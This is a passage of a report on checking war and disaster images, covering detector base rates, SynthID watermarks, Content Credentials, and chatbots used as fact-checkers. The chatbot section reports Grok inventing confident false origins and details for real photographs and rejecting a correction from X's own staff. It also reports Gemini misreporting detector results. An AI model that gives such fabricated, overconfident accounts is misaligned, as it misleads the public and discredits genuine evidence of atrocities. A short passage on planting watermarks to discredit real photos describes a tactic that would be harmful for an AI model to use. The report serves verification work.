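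A platform can improve precision without changing the detector by checking only pictures that already look doubtful for other reasons. If that raised the share of fakes among the checked pictures from 2% to 30%, Gemini's precision would rise from 44% to 94%. This works only if the doubts are well founded. Many people suspected the café video because of a rumour and a misread still.

The same arithmetic applies to a single score. Suppose a detector gives a picture a 96.9% probability of being fake, and that this probability is accurate for a collection that is half fake. The odds that the picture is fake are then about 31 to 1. If only 2% of the pictures are fake, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score gives odds of 31 to 49, a probability of about 39%. If 30% of the pictures are fake, the probability is 93%.

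Requiring two detectors to agree is of limited help. If two average visual detectors made independent errors, together they would wrongly flag about 1.3% of real photographs but catch only 7.6% of fakes. If 2% of images were fake, they would flag 132 real photographs for every 15 fakes. The errors may not be independent. Singh and colleagues found that three versions of one detector failed on the same files because they all prepared images in the same way.

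### Setting the threshold from the costs

How sure a platform should be before it flags an image depends on the harm each kind of error does. Let A be the cost of flagging a genuine image and B the cost of leaving a fake unflagged. If an image has probability q of being fake, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q)A, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of qB. Flagging is the better choice when qB is greater than (1 − q)A, which means

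q > A / (A + B).

If the two errors are equally bad, the platform should flag images that are more than 50% likely to be fake. If a flag means deletion, and wrongly deleting a genuine photograph is five times as bad as missing a fake, the threshold rises to 83%. If a flag only adds a small label, and missing a fake is five times as bad as wrongly labelling a genuine photograph, it falls to 17%. The harm of missing a fake should include only the harm that a flag would prevent. Once most of the audience has seen a fake, a label prevents less harm, so the platform should be more certain before adding one.

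To use the rule, the operator has to turn a detector's score s into the probability q. Let L(s) be how many times more common that score is among fakes than among genuine photographs. The odds that the image is fake are

q / (1 − q) = L(s) × p / (1 − p),

so the operator should flag it when

L(s) > (A / B) × (1 − p) / p.

The table gives the value that L has to exceed.

| Costs | 2% of images fake | 30% of images fake |
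|---|---|---|
| Missing a fake is five times as bad | 9.8 | 0.5 |
| Equal costs | 49 | 2.3 |
| A wrong flag is five times as bad | 245 | 11.7 |

For a detector that gives only a yes or no, L for a flag is R / F, which is about 38 for Gemini and 2.4 for the average visual detector. At a base rate of 30%, a flag from Gemini is strong enough to act on even when a wrong flag is five times as bad as a missed fake. At 2%, it isn't strong enough even when the two errors are equally bad. NewsGuard applied a fixed cut-off of 50%, which doesn't adjust for the base rate or for how bad each error is. 404 Media found a tool that gave a genuine photograph of a journalist killed in Gaza a 52% chance of being artificial, so the photograph would count as AI-generated under that cut-off.

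Estimating L requires both fakes and genuine photographs, and few fakes are confirmed early in a new war. An operator can instead set a limit on wrong flags using genuine photographs alone, as Pandey did with his 5% limit. That limit would allow 490 wrong flags among the 9,800 genuine photographs in the 2% example, so a platform would need a much stricter limit and enough photographs to test it. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of genuine photographs, a tester needs about 300 genuine photographs with no errors, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. The test photographs should include smoke, blur and copies forwarded through messaging apps.

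## What can watermarks and signed file histories prove?

Watermarks and Content Credentials are signals that a toolmaker or photographer adds on purpose, unlike the traces AI-image detectors look for, which a generator leaves by accident. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a picture's pixels that a matching detector can read. Content Credentials are a signed record, attached to the file, of where a picture came from and how people have edited it. Both can be strong evidence of a picture's origin, but neither shows whether its caption is true.

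### How a watermark works

Google announced its watermark, SynthID, in August 2023 and had put it in more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of two neural networks. An encoder adds the mark after the generator has finished the picture, so the same encoder works with any generator. A decoder checks images for the mark.

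Engineers train the encoder f and the decoder g on pictures that they have randomly cropped, compressed, rotated or otherwise changed. For a picture x and a random change τ, g should classify τ(f(x)) as "marked" and τ(x) as "unmarked". The marked picture f(x) must also look the same as x to a viewer. A stronger mark survives more damage but is easier to see.

The decoder produces a score, which the operator compares with the scores of test pictures. If m of n unmarked test pictures score at least as high as the one in question, then

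p = (1 + m) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked test pictures score at least as high as the picture being checked, the p-value is 0.05%, so an unmarked picture would rarely score so high. A similar comparison with marked pictures shows whether the score is unusually low for a marked one. When the score doesn't clearly fit either group, the system can return no verdict.

Gowal and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version of their watermark for outside companies on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of change. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, the detector found the mark in 99.98% of marked pictures under milder settings and in 99.72% with each change at its harshest setting. The next best of the eight models they compared found 90.6% under the milder settings. The developers chose the changes and their limits, so these figures don't cover everything people do to pictures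 online.

### How Content Credentials work

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the standard for Content Credentials. A camera or program creates a record in three steps.

1. It writes down statements about the picture, such as when a camera took it or which edits someone made.
2. It adds a cryptographic hash of the picture, which ties the record to that exact version.
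3. It signs the record with a private key, and a certificate identifies the key's holder.

Anyone can check a signed file history by recalculating the hash and verifying the signature. If someone has altered a pixel of the image or a word of the record since the signing, the check fails. C2PA recommends a new record at each significant event, such as taking the photograph or exporting it from an editing program.

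A signed file history can have gaps, because some programs change a picture without updating its record. According to C2PA (2025), a later program can sign the new version, and viewers then have to decide whether they trust that signer. A valid signature doesn't establish that the statements in the record are true. For example, a press office could record the wrong date for a photograph and sign it, and the signature would be valid.

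### What each result supports

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark found | One of the company's tools made or edited the picture | How much the tool changed, and whether the caption is true |
| No watermark found | Almost nothing | Whether another tool made the picture, or the mark was lost |
| Valid Content Credentials | The signer vouched for this record, and the file hasn't changed since | Whether the signer's statements are true |
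| Content Credentials that fail the check | The file or its record has changed, or the signature is bad | Whether the change was harmless |
| No Content Credentials | Nothing | Whether the picture ever had any |

Failing to find a watermark proves little, partly because each detector reads only certain marks. OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026, but according to EBU Spotlight's (2026) guide for broadcasters, Google's detector recognises only pictures made with Google's tools, and OpenAI's detector recognises only pictures made with OpenAI's tools. Meta has a separate watermark, Content Seal, with its own detector. A fact-checker may therefore need to try several sites, and none of them will recognise a ChatGPT picture made before OpenAI added the watermark.

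Suppose that 200 of 10,000 crisis pictures are AI-made, and that half of those carry a mark the detector can read. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would flag about 100 AI pictures and 10 genuine ones, so 91% of its flags would be right. About 100 of the 9,890 unflagged pictures would still be AI-made, so finding no mark would lower the chance that a picture is AI-made from 2% to only 1%. If 30% of the pictures were AI-made, finding no mark would lower the chance to about 18%.

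A mark also doesn't show whether a caption is true. In May 2026, people shared a picture of a huge crowd, claiming it showed that month's Unite the Kingdom march in Britain. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn't show last weekend's Unite the Kingdom march* reports that the picture carried a SynthID mark, which meant that Google's AI had made or edited it. A real photograph of the march would carry the same mark if someone had sharpened it with Google's AI. The stronger evidence against the caption was that the picture had been online since at least February.

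### The Nepal flood pictures

On 26 August 2026 a flash flood struck the border region between Nepal and China. By the next day Facebook users were sharing a pair of pictures that seemed to show a Nepalese town before and after the flood. In *Fact Check*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Thompson (2026) describes uploading the pair to OpenAI's verification tool, first as one composite image and then as two separate pictures. The tool found a SynthID watermark in all three uploads.

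Checking the halves separately was sensible, because a mark in the composite might have come from only one half. The marks didn't prove that OpenAI's tools had made all of each picture, since an edited photograph can carry one too. Thompson also compared the pictures with Trishuli Bazaar, the town named in an Instagram post, and found that the landscape didn't match.

*Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster* (Nicholas, 2026) reports that the Australian fact-checking service AAP FactCheck got the same result from OpenAI's tool. Meta had already labelled the post "AI content". But other posts about the flood used real footage of a 2021 landslide in Japan and a 2025 disaster in India, and one of them had more than 360,000 views. A watermark check couldn't expose those clips, because no AI tool had made them. A reverse image search identified the Japanese footage.

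SynthID can also survive a lot of resharing. In July 2026, the fact-checking site Snopes found the mark in a fake picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, even though people had screenshotted it, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

### Cropped pictures and lost marks

Meta launched Content Seal that same month with its image generator, Muse Image. The company said that the mark would survive if users "cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted" a picture, as Yildirim (2026), in *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*, recounts. The news agency Reuters generated 40 pictures and ran them through Meta's detector, which recognised all of them. Reuters then cropped each picture to between about a third and a half of its original size. The detector missed 55% of the cropped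 versions, according to the Reuters report carried by GDN Online, so it recognised only 18 of the 40. (Yildirim gives 55% as the share it recognised, though she also writes that it missed more than half.)

In the Reuters analysis of 40 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed is roughly 38–71%, so the true rate is uncertain but high. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Cropping removes some of the pixels that carry the mark. Reuters published the analysis four months after Meta's Oversight Board urged the company to invest in stronger detection tools.

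People often crop pictures for ordinary reasons, such as fitting a phone screen or cutting out another user's comments. SynthID also has limits. EBU Spotlight found that Google's detector missed the watermark in a photograph of a screen showing an AI-made picture.

### Wrong answers from Google's tools

For a time, most people could check for Google's watermarks only through Gemini, the company's chatbot. Gemini calls the SynthID detector and reports the result in words, and it can misreport a correct result.

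In *Warning*, another Lead Stories article, Schenk reports that Gemini can give a wrong answer when it checks two files for a SynthID mark in the same chat. He found the fault while investigating a video. He made a picture of a robot and a short video with Gemini, then took a photograph and a video with his phone. In each of four chats, he uploaded one file, asked whether it had the mark, then did the same with a second file. Two chats began with a real file and two with an AI-made one. Each time, Gemini repeated its first answer, so it reported a mark on real files that followed AI-made ones and missed the mark on AI-made files that followed real ones.

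Schenk thought the fault was probably in the connection between the chatbot and the detector. He advised users to start a new chat for every file. On 16 July 2026 Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the problem worldwide, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this.

An earlier case remains unexplained. On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour before, the homeland security secretary had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide if Its Own AI Made Doctored Photo* (2026) reports that Gemini gave three different answers about the White House picture:

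- In the first test, it said SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in the picture and in a cropped copy.
- In the second, it called the picture "an authentic photograph" and didn't mention SynthID, though the journalists had asked for it by name.
- In the third, it said SynthID showed that Google's AI hadn't made the picture, but that another company's might have.

The second answer was wrong, since the White House didn't dispute that someone had altered the picture. In that answer, Gemini also described Levy Armstrong as stoic, which fits the other version, so it may have confused the two. The Intercept couldn't tell whether the first test had reported a mark that wasn't there or the third had missed a real one. Google couldn't reproduce the first result and gave no explanation. The fault Schenk found doesn't fully explain it, because in the first test Gemini gave different results for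 different files in the same chat.

In October 2026 Google opened a separate SynthID website to the public, so people could check files without using the chatbot. BriefTea's *Real or AI?* reports that Google was already receiving a million verification requests a day. If Google's detector had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and most of those files had no watermark, it would wrongly identify a watermark nearly 1,000 times a day.

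Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had classed five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The politicians said the results were wrong, and Full Fact called the pictures "apparently real". Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that at least some of the results were mistaken, though the politicians' denials alone don't prove it.

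### Deliberate false marks

An attacker can also try to plant a false signal. Gowal and colleagues designed SynthID to resist forged watermarks, among other threats, but they consider perfect security impossible. In a February 2026 report on these methods, Microsoft warned about "reversal attacks", which make real pictures look AI-made or AI-made ones look real (summarised in Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media*, 2026).

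Someone could discredit a real photograph without forging a watermark. They could ask an AI tool to brighten a picture of a bombed hospital slightly, then circulate the copy with the tool's watermark in it. A detector would correctly flag the copy as edited with the tool, and viewers might conclude that the bombing was invented. An earlier, unmarked copy would be the best evidence against that conclusion.

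Combining the two methods makes such attacks harder. According to a Microsoft interview about the report, linking Content Credentials to a watermark can give relatively high confidence about a picture's origin. The Decoder reports that 40 of the other combinations of signals Microsoft examined gave weaker evidence or none, and that the company recommended that public tools show only high-confidence results.

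### AI labels on lightly edited photographs

A label that appears whenever someone has used AI can mislead viewers even if it is technically correct. In 2024 Meta put the label "Made with AI" on real photographs that people had only lightly edited in Photoshop. *Meta Changes 'Made With AI' Policy After Mislabeling Images* explains that Photoshop added metadata to exported files stating that some Photoshop features use generative AI. Meta's software read this metadata and applied the label, which the photographers couldn't remove. Meta changed its policy after complaints.

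The metadata recorded which tool someone had used, but viewers thought the label described the whole picture. Removing a speck of dust from a photograph of a burning street could produce the same label as adding the fire. A truthful photograph could also get an AI label because a witness had used AI to blur a bystander's face.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 make a more useful distinction between minor edits and AI manipulation. According to *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), adding or removing objects and changing faces count as AI manipulation under the guidelines, but cropping, colour adjustment, compression and minor technical corrections don't. To apply this rule, software would need information about what each edit did. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) notes that a draft EU code of practice encourages companies to record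 the type of operation in the metadata, so that a label could read "object added" or "colours adjusted".

People who make pictures have reason to worry about a label that says only that AI was used. One creator interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) had used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout and hadn't disclosed it, partly out of fear that viewers would assume AI had made the entire post. LeeYouk also cites experiments by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, in which labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI pictures, but also more sceptical of true claims with labelled pictures. False claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made pictures became more believable. In a disaster, the same effect would make old photographs with false new captions more believable.

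### What survives an upload

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested how platforms treat these signals. On 21 September 2026 they made 17 realistic pictures and videos with ten AI tools, and found machine-readable signals in 15 of the files. They then uploaded the files to four platforms and checked for automatic labels 24 hours later.

| Platform | Uploads labelled as AI |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
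| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube (videos only) | 5 of 8 |
| Total | 36 of 59 (61%) |

TikTok missed both of the OpenAI files, although they carried Content Credentials and a SynthID mark. YouTube missed the OpenAI video. In March, YouTube had correctly labelled all the OpenAI content in a test by the publication Indicator, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. The September test used only one or two files per tool, too few to give a precise rate for any of them, but the misses show that a missing label is poor evidence that a picture is real.

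When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could read. Metadata is stored separately from the pixels, so a platform can lose it whenever it makes a new copy of the file. A watermark stays in the pixels unless an edit damages it.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to put machine-readable marks in the output of their AI tools. Systems already on the market by then were given four more months to comply. The rule should increase the share of AI pictures that are marked when created, but it won't stop people from removing the marks.

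### Credentials for witnesses

Content Credentials can also help people prove that a picture is real. A camera or phone app that supports the standard can sign a photograph as the user takes it. If the record includes a trustworthy date, it can distinguish this morning's photograph of a flooded street from one taken in the same place seven years earlier. The signature can also show an editor that the file has not changed since it was signed, which is useful when opponents claim that a photograph of an atrocity is AI-generated.

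A signature authenticates the file but doesn't prove that the scene was real, so a camera will also sign a photo of an AI-made picture on a screen. The dates and places in a record depend on the device's clock and location settings. Campus Technology notes that signing is weaker on a local device without the security controls of a cloud service. Someone who extracted a phone's signing key could attach a valid record to a fake.

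An accurate record can endanger a witness in a war, because a name, device identifier or exact location could lead soldiers or police to the person who took the picture. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* lists several protections, including anonymous signing, signing under a pseudonym and removing sensitive details. The standard doesn't require any sensitive information. If someone removes a detail, the new record shows the removal, according to C2PA's guidance, so a reader can tell a redacted history from a complete one.

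These protections have drawbacks. An anonymous signature gives a stranger less reason to trust the date and place. If a witness signs many photographs with the same pseudonym, anyone who identifies the witness from one photograph can attribute the rest. As a compromise, the witness could send the full file privately to a newsroom or human rights group, which could check it and publish a redacted copy under its own signature. The public would then have to trust that organisation, and the witness would have to trust it to keep the original safe.

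Recovering a record lost on upload creates a similar conflict. A service can keep a copy of the record in a database and use a watermark or perceptual hash to match it to a picture that has lost its metadata. But someone who finds the picture might then recover details the witness thought were gone. C2PA recommends making the feature optional and explaining the risks to users.

A witness who wants to keep the evidence should save the original file before posting a copy. Platforms and viewers shouldn't treat a missing record as suspicious, because the photographer may have used an older phone, sent the picture through an app that removed the metadata, or deleted the record to stay safe.

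## What happens when people ask a chatbot whether a picture is real?

On X, anyone can tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, under a post and ask where a picture comes from. Grok replies publicly, usually within about a minute. *Fact-check? True!* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about and found that 84% had no Community Note, so Grok was the only one of X's two checking tools to offer an answer on those posts.

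People ask chatbots whether pictures are real more often in a crisis. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* counted 1.8 million mentions of Grok on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, compared with a daily average of 1.27 million. On 5 March Elon Musk, who owns X, encouraged users to fact-check any post with Grok.

An AI-image detector only estimates whether a picture is AI-made. A chatbot can also name a place, a date and an event, and it can get these wrong. It may correctly treat a photograph as real but attribute it to an older disaster, which makes an accurate caption look false.

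### The graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026, a US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported that around 170 people had died, most of them children. Four months later, the US government had still not directly accepted blame, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026). On 2 March, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of freshly dug graves. Reuters published it the same day, crediting an Iranian government media office.

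*Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026), by the Iran-focused fact-checking site Factnameh, reports that Grok attributed pictures of the graves to Jakarta, Indonesia. Other users who asked about the same pictures got a different explanation. In India, Shashank Shekhar Jha, a lawyer and political influencer, told a spokesperson for the opposition Congress party that the photograph she had shared showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. His post drew more than 600,000 views, according to Alt News' *Mass burial of students in Iran* (2026). It isn't clear whether he got the idea from Grok. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) recounts that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called the photograph AI-generated.

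Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the photograph to Araghchi's post and the Reuters copy. It then matched another picture of the burial site, one of four that the Iranian embassy in India had posted, to the view of Minab's cemetery on Google Maps.

A map can confirm the place but not the date. The evidence for the date came from Reuters' record and journalists' separate confirmation of the strike. Malachy Browne, who worked on *The New York Times*' investigation, explains the method in GIJN's *New York Times's Malachy Browne on the Future of Visual Investigations*. Videos of the attack had appeared online within about 30 minutes of each other. After working out where they were filmed, he could confirm that the school and the military site beside it were hit in the same wave of attacks. Satellite images then showed that the strikes were very precise.

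Genuine and fake pictures of the same event were circulating together. Full Fact investigated a different burial picture, which didn't match the official photographs of the graves and was judged by a forensics expert to be AI-generated. People also couldn't rely on who had posted a picture. Iran's embassy in India shared genuine photographs of the burial, while its embassy in Austria posted a picture of a bloodstained schoolbag that carried SynthID, Google's watermark for AI content, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*.

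### One school, three countries

Grok also gave several origins for footage of the ruined school. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) follows its answers about one video. Grok told some users that the video showed the aftermath of the 2014 Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. When one of them asked for proof, Grok linked to a 2014 NBC report that looked nothing like the video. A user pointed this out, and Grok replied that the two were identical, down to a silver car, and that no strike on an Iranian school had happened.

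Other users got a different wrong answer, that the video came from a 2021 attack on a girls' school in Kabul. Some were correctly told that it came from Minab. Grok told a Spanish-speaking user that the picture matched the day's bombing "100%", but the wrong answers sounded no less certain. The journalist Nilo Tabrizy confirmed the location by matching the building to its coordinates in Minab.

Social media users cited Grok's Kabul answer to accuse the public broadcaster RTVE and other outlets in Spain of illustrating the strike with a fake image. The image was real. According to RTVE's fact-checkers, whose account EBU summarises, Grok repeated for hours that it was old and called the media reports a hoax, while accepting claims from accounts that offered no evidence. The Spanish news agency EFE had the same problem with a video it had published. *Iranian citizens protest in Tehran against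 the bombings* (2026), a column in the Catalan newspaper Ara, notes that the correction didn't go viral, although the error had.

### Photographs from Gaza

Grok had made similar mistakes the previous summer, when news agencies were publishing photographs of hungry children in Gaza. All four pictures below were from Gaza and were then no more than a few weeks old.

| Photograph | Grok's answer |
|---|---|
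| A girl begging for food in Gaza City, by Abdel Kareem Hana for AP, 26 July 2025 | A Yazidi girl fleeing Islamic State in Iraq, August 2014 |
| Two-year-old Yazan with his mother, for AP, 23 July 2025 | A hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, 2016 |
| A starving child, by Omar al-Qattaa for AFP, July 2025 | Yemen, 2016 |
| Nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in her mother's arms, by al-Qattaa for AFP, 2 August 2025 | Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, October 2018 |

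The first picture had appeared, correctly captioned, in an X post with more than five million views. Grok's replies named the same wrong event but gave different details. *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025), from the German broadcaster DW, describes a reply that dated the photograph to 10 August 2014. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) describes another that gave 11 August and credited a named Reuters photographer. The dates and the photographer's name were wrong, though such exact details make an answer look researched. AP's archive had 11 photographs of the scene, including one of the same girl from another angle.

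Grok's error about Yazan began with a neutral question. US senator Bernie Sanders had posted pictures of the boy and his mother, and a user asked Grok which year the pictures were from. Users then filled the replies with Grok's claim that the pictures had nothing to do with Gaza.

The photograph of Mariam Dawwas caused a political row in France when Aymeric Caron, a left-wing member of parliament who supports the Palestinian cause, posted it. People accused him of spreading disinformation because Grok had placed the photograph in Yemen. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that users had also accused the newspaper *Libération* of manipulation for publishing al-Qattaa's July photograph. Mariam's mother told AFP that her daughter's weight had fallen from 25 kilograms before the war to nine.

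Grok eventually corrected its answer about Mariam, but the next day it gave the Yemen answer again. The same thing happened with Hana's photograph. Early on 28 July, after users had objected and added context notes, Grok correctly named the photographer, the date and Gaza City. About 30 hours later it was again identifying the girl as a Yazidi in Iraq.

### Where the wrong answers come from

Outsiders can see a chatbot's answers but not how it produced them, so any explanation is partly inference. The most likely explanation involves the training data. A multimodal model learns from huge numbers of captioned pictures, then writes the words that best fit the picture and the question. A crowd outside a ruined school resembles pictures captioned "Peshawar" or "Kabul". Dirga found a possible source for the Yazidi error, a 2014 Reuters photograph of a Yazidi girl who looks vaguely like the girl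 in Gaza. A similar scene may be enough for the model to produce that caption, even without a matching photograph.

A chatbot that relies on memory can name only events from before its training ended, so when it misidentifies a new photograph, it tends to attribute it to an older event. This error is particularly damaging because old pictures are often passed off as new during wars, and the wrong answer sounds like an ordinary fact-check.

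Searching the web could fill the gap, but Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) warns that chatbots with search may not be set up to use it well for breaking news. A chatbot can also base its search on a wrong guess about the picture. If it searches for "Peshawar school attack" instead of the picture itself, it will find plenty of reliable reports about Peshawar, which may be how Grok came to cite NBC.

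The pages a chatbot finds may also be false. The Catalan broadcaster 3Cat, cited by RTÉ, thought that misinformation on X had shaped Grok's answer about Kabul, because X users were already claiming that the school strike was propaganda. Grok described its method to RTÉ as pattern recognition, cross-referencing and looking for visual faults, with help from posts on X. A chatbot's description of its own workings is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with 3Cat's explanation.

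A chatbot's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. When one user asked Grok whether the Gaza picture was "from 2014", its answer began with "Yes". Factnameh describes a probably AI-generated video of missiles raining down. In English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date, but in Arabic it linked the video to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy programme at Poynter, told Factnameh that Grok partly guesses what an image shows from the words in the question.

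Finally, a chatbot's answer usually includes no measure of doubt. A detector's score is often misleading, but an operator can test it and set a threshold. The reader has nothing to adjust in a sentence such as "this is Jakarta". RTÉ cites research by OpenAI that found training rewards language models for guessing instead of expressing uncertainty.

This also helps explain the relapses. When a user corrects a chatbot, the correction becomes part of that conversation but doesn't change the underlying model, so the chatbot may make the original association again when the next person asks. Louis de Diesbach, a technology ethicist interviewed by Orsini and Mahieddine, made much the same point about training data.

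### Is Grok biased, or just wrong?

Some experts suspect that Grok's instructions play a part. Adam Berry, an AI specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, pointed Dirga to a line instructing Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased" when it handles controversial questions. That instruction could make the chatbot discount a news agency's caption. De Diesbach thought Grok's answers reflected Musk's politics.

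Bias can't be the whole explanation, because a chatbot from another company made the same mistake. When AFP asked Le Chat about the photograph of Mariam Dawwas, it also gave Yemen as the location, even though its French developer, Mistral, trains it partly on AFP articles. Grok's errors also don't all favour one side. It has accepted fake footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and rejected real pictures from Gaza and Iran. The instruction may still have made Grok slower to accept corrections from journalists, but a strong false match could have had the same effect, and these cases aren't enough to tell the two apart.

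Grok sometimes repeated a wrong answer even after someone at X corrected it. After Israeli strikes on Tehran in March 2026, a real video showed fire running along a street's drainage channels. Grok identified it as a 2017 wildfire beside a Los Angeles motorway. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told Grok to revise its answer using the Community Note, but it repeated the claim and said that the Persian road signs in the video, which were good evidence that it came from Iran, were the result of editing.

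### What 130,000 posts can show

The largest study of Grok in a war is *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), an American group that investigates online disinformation. DFRLab collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June 2025. It then used GPT-4.1 to pick out the posts about the conflict, of which there were nearly 130,000. Almost half of these dealt with misinformation and verification.

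The researchers looked closely at particular cases rather than checking all 130,000 answers, so the study gives no overall error rate. The most informative case was an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, which drew more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it challenged people to check it with Grok. Users tagged the chatbot 353 times, and it replied 312 times.

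Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed damage to Tel Aviv's airport. Including replies that said it showed damage to a different airport brings the share to 34%. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It also said the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", though the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

A 31% error rate is a bigger problem when many people ask. If each answer had an independent 31% chance of being wrong, five people asking would have an 84% chance of getting at least one false confirmation (1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84). Anyone who wanted to believe the video could keep asking, then post a screenshot of the answer they liked. Taking the majority of five answers would reduce the error rate to about 18%, but only if the errors were independent. It wouldn't help with a mistake the chatbot makes nearly every time.

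Grok's answers improved once the note was visible. It cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though some replies still called the footage real. The chatbot was so most useful after people had already checked the video. It was more reliable when asked about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, consistently answering in more than 170 replies that it couldn't verify the claim.

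### Full Fact's 39 errors

From February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini a neutrally worded question just before publishing each fact-check, then asked again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 before its articles appeared and six after. Some of these errors involved several models. For example, ChatGPT and all three versions of Gemini mistook a video of a September 2025 march for one held in May 2026, and Full Fact counted this as one error.

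Several errors concerned the Iran war. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same with a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Grok and ChatGPT misidentified a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv.

Publishing a fact-check often helped. Grok stopped calling a fake picture of Jewish charity ambulances on fire real, and cited Full Fact's article as its reason. But it still accepted the power plant picture as real, and two Gemini models still accepted a fake photograph of Earth supposedly taken on NASA's Artemis II mission.

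Full Fact didn't publish the number of questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. The selection of claims also limits the trial, because fact-checkers mostly write about things that are false. The trial was therefore good at finding fakes that chatbots accept but had few chances to find genuine photographs that they reject, so it can't show how often chatbots make mistakes like the ones about Minab and Gaza.

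The companies objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the image files. The second objection has some merit. When asked about a picture of a supposed political rally in Wigan, ChatGPT described a car boot sale and Gemini 3.1 Pro described the back of a bus, which suggests that the models may not have had access to the picture. But someone who pastes a link into a chatbot could have the same problem, and might not notice if the invented answer were more plausible.

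Google objected that some of the Gemini models were out of date. After Full Fact got in touch, Google retested the same claims on the Gemini website and said the chatbot consistently debunked them. By then, Full Fact's articles were online for Gemini to find. The retest suggests that the consumer version handles known falsehoods well, but it doesn't show that Gemini would have recognised these claims as false on the first day.

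### Search results with an AI summary

Google Lens, a reverse image search tool, sometimes puts an AI-written summary, called an AI overview, above its results. For Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), fact-checkers ran stills from misleading videos they had already investigated through Lens. For at least ten of the videos, the overviews failed to recognise fakes or made false claims.

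In four cases the overviews repeated the false story from social media. One described a beach in India as Dover, where the posts claimed that asylum seekers were landing. Results also changed from one search to the next. The overviews described one still from a video game clip as an air defence gun and another, taken moments apart from the same clip, as a SpaceX rocket.

Google blamed the search results rather than the summaries. It said Lens had found web pages and posts that combined a matching picture with a false caption, and the summary drew on those. If so, a false caption that spreads widely can be treated as evidence for itself. People who read only the summary will also miss any older page with a different caption, which they might have noticed by scrolling through the results.

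### Why the same models do well in tests

General multimodal models were the best group in Yu and colleagues' October 2026 test on AI images from the news, and some wrongly flagged very few photographs. They can also be good at working out where a picture was taken. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, by the investigative group Bellingcat, reports 500 tests run in June 2025. The best ChatGPT model beat Google Lens, but Lens beat most of the other models. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on written claims rather than pictures, asking about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories, although AI summaries above search results did worse.

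These results don't contradict the failures, because the tests measured different things. Yu and colleagues tested whether models could tell if AI had made or altered an image. By that standard, calling the picture of the graves at Minab "a real photograph of Jakarta" is correct, because the answer identifies the picture as real. A model could have a false-positive rate of zero in their test and still name the wrong country for every photograph.

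Bohacek (2025) tested whether six language models could judge if a news photograph's place and time of origin suited the story it accompanied. The results were promising for place but weaker for date and time. That weakness matters most when old and new pictures of similar events circulate together.

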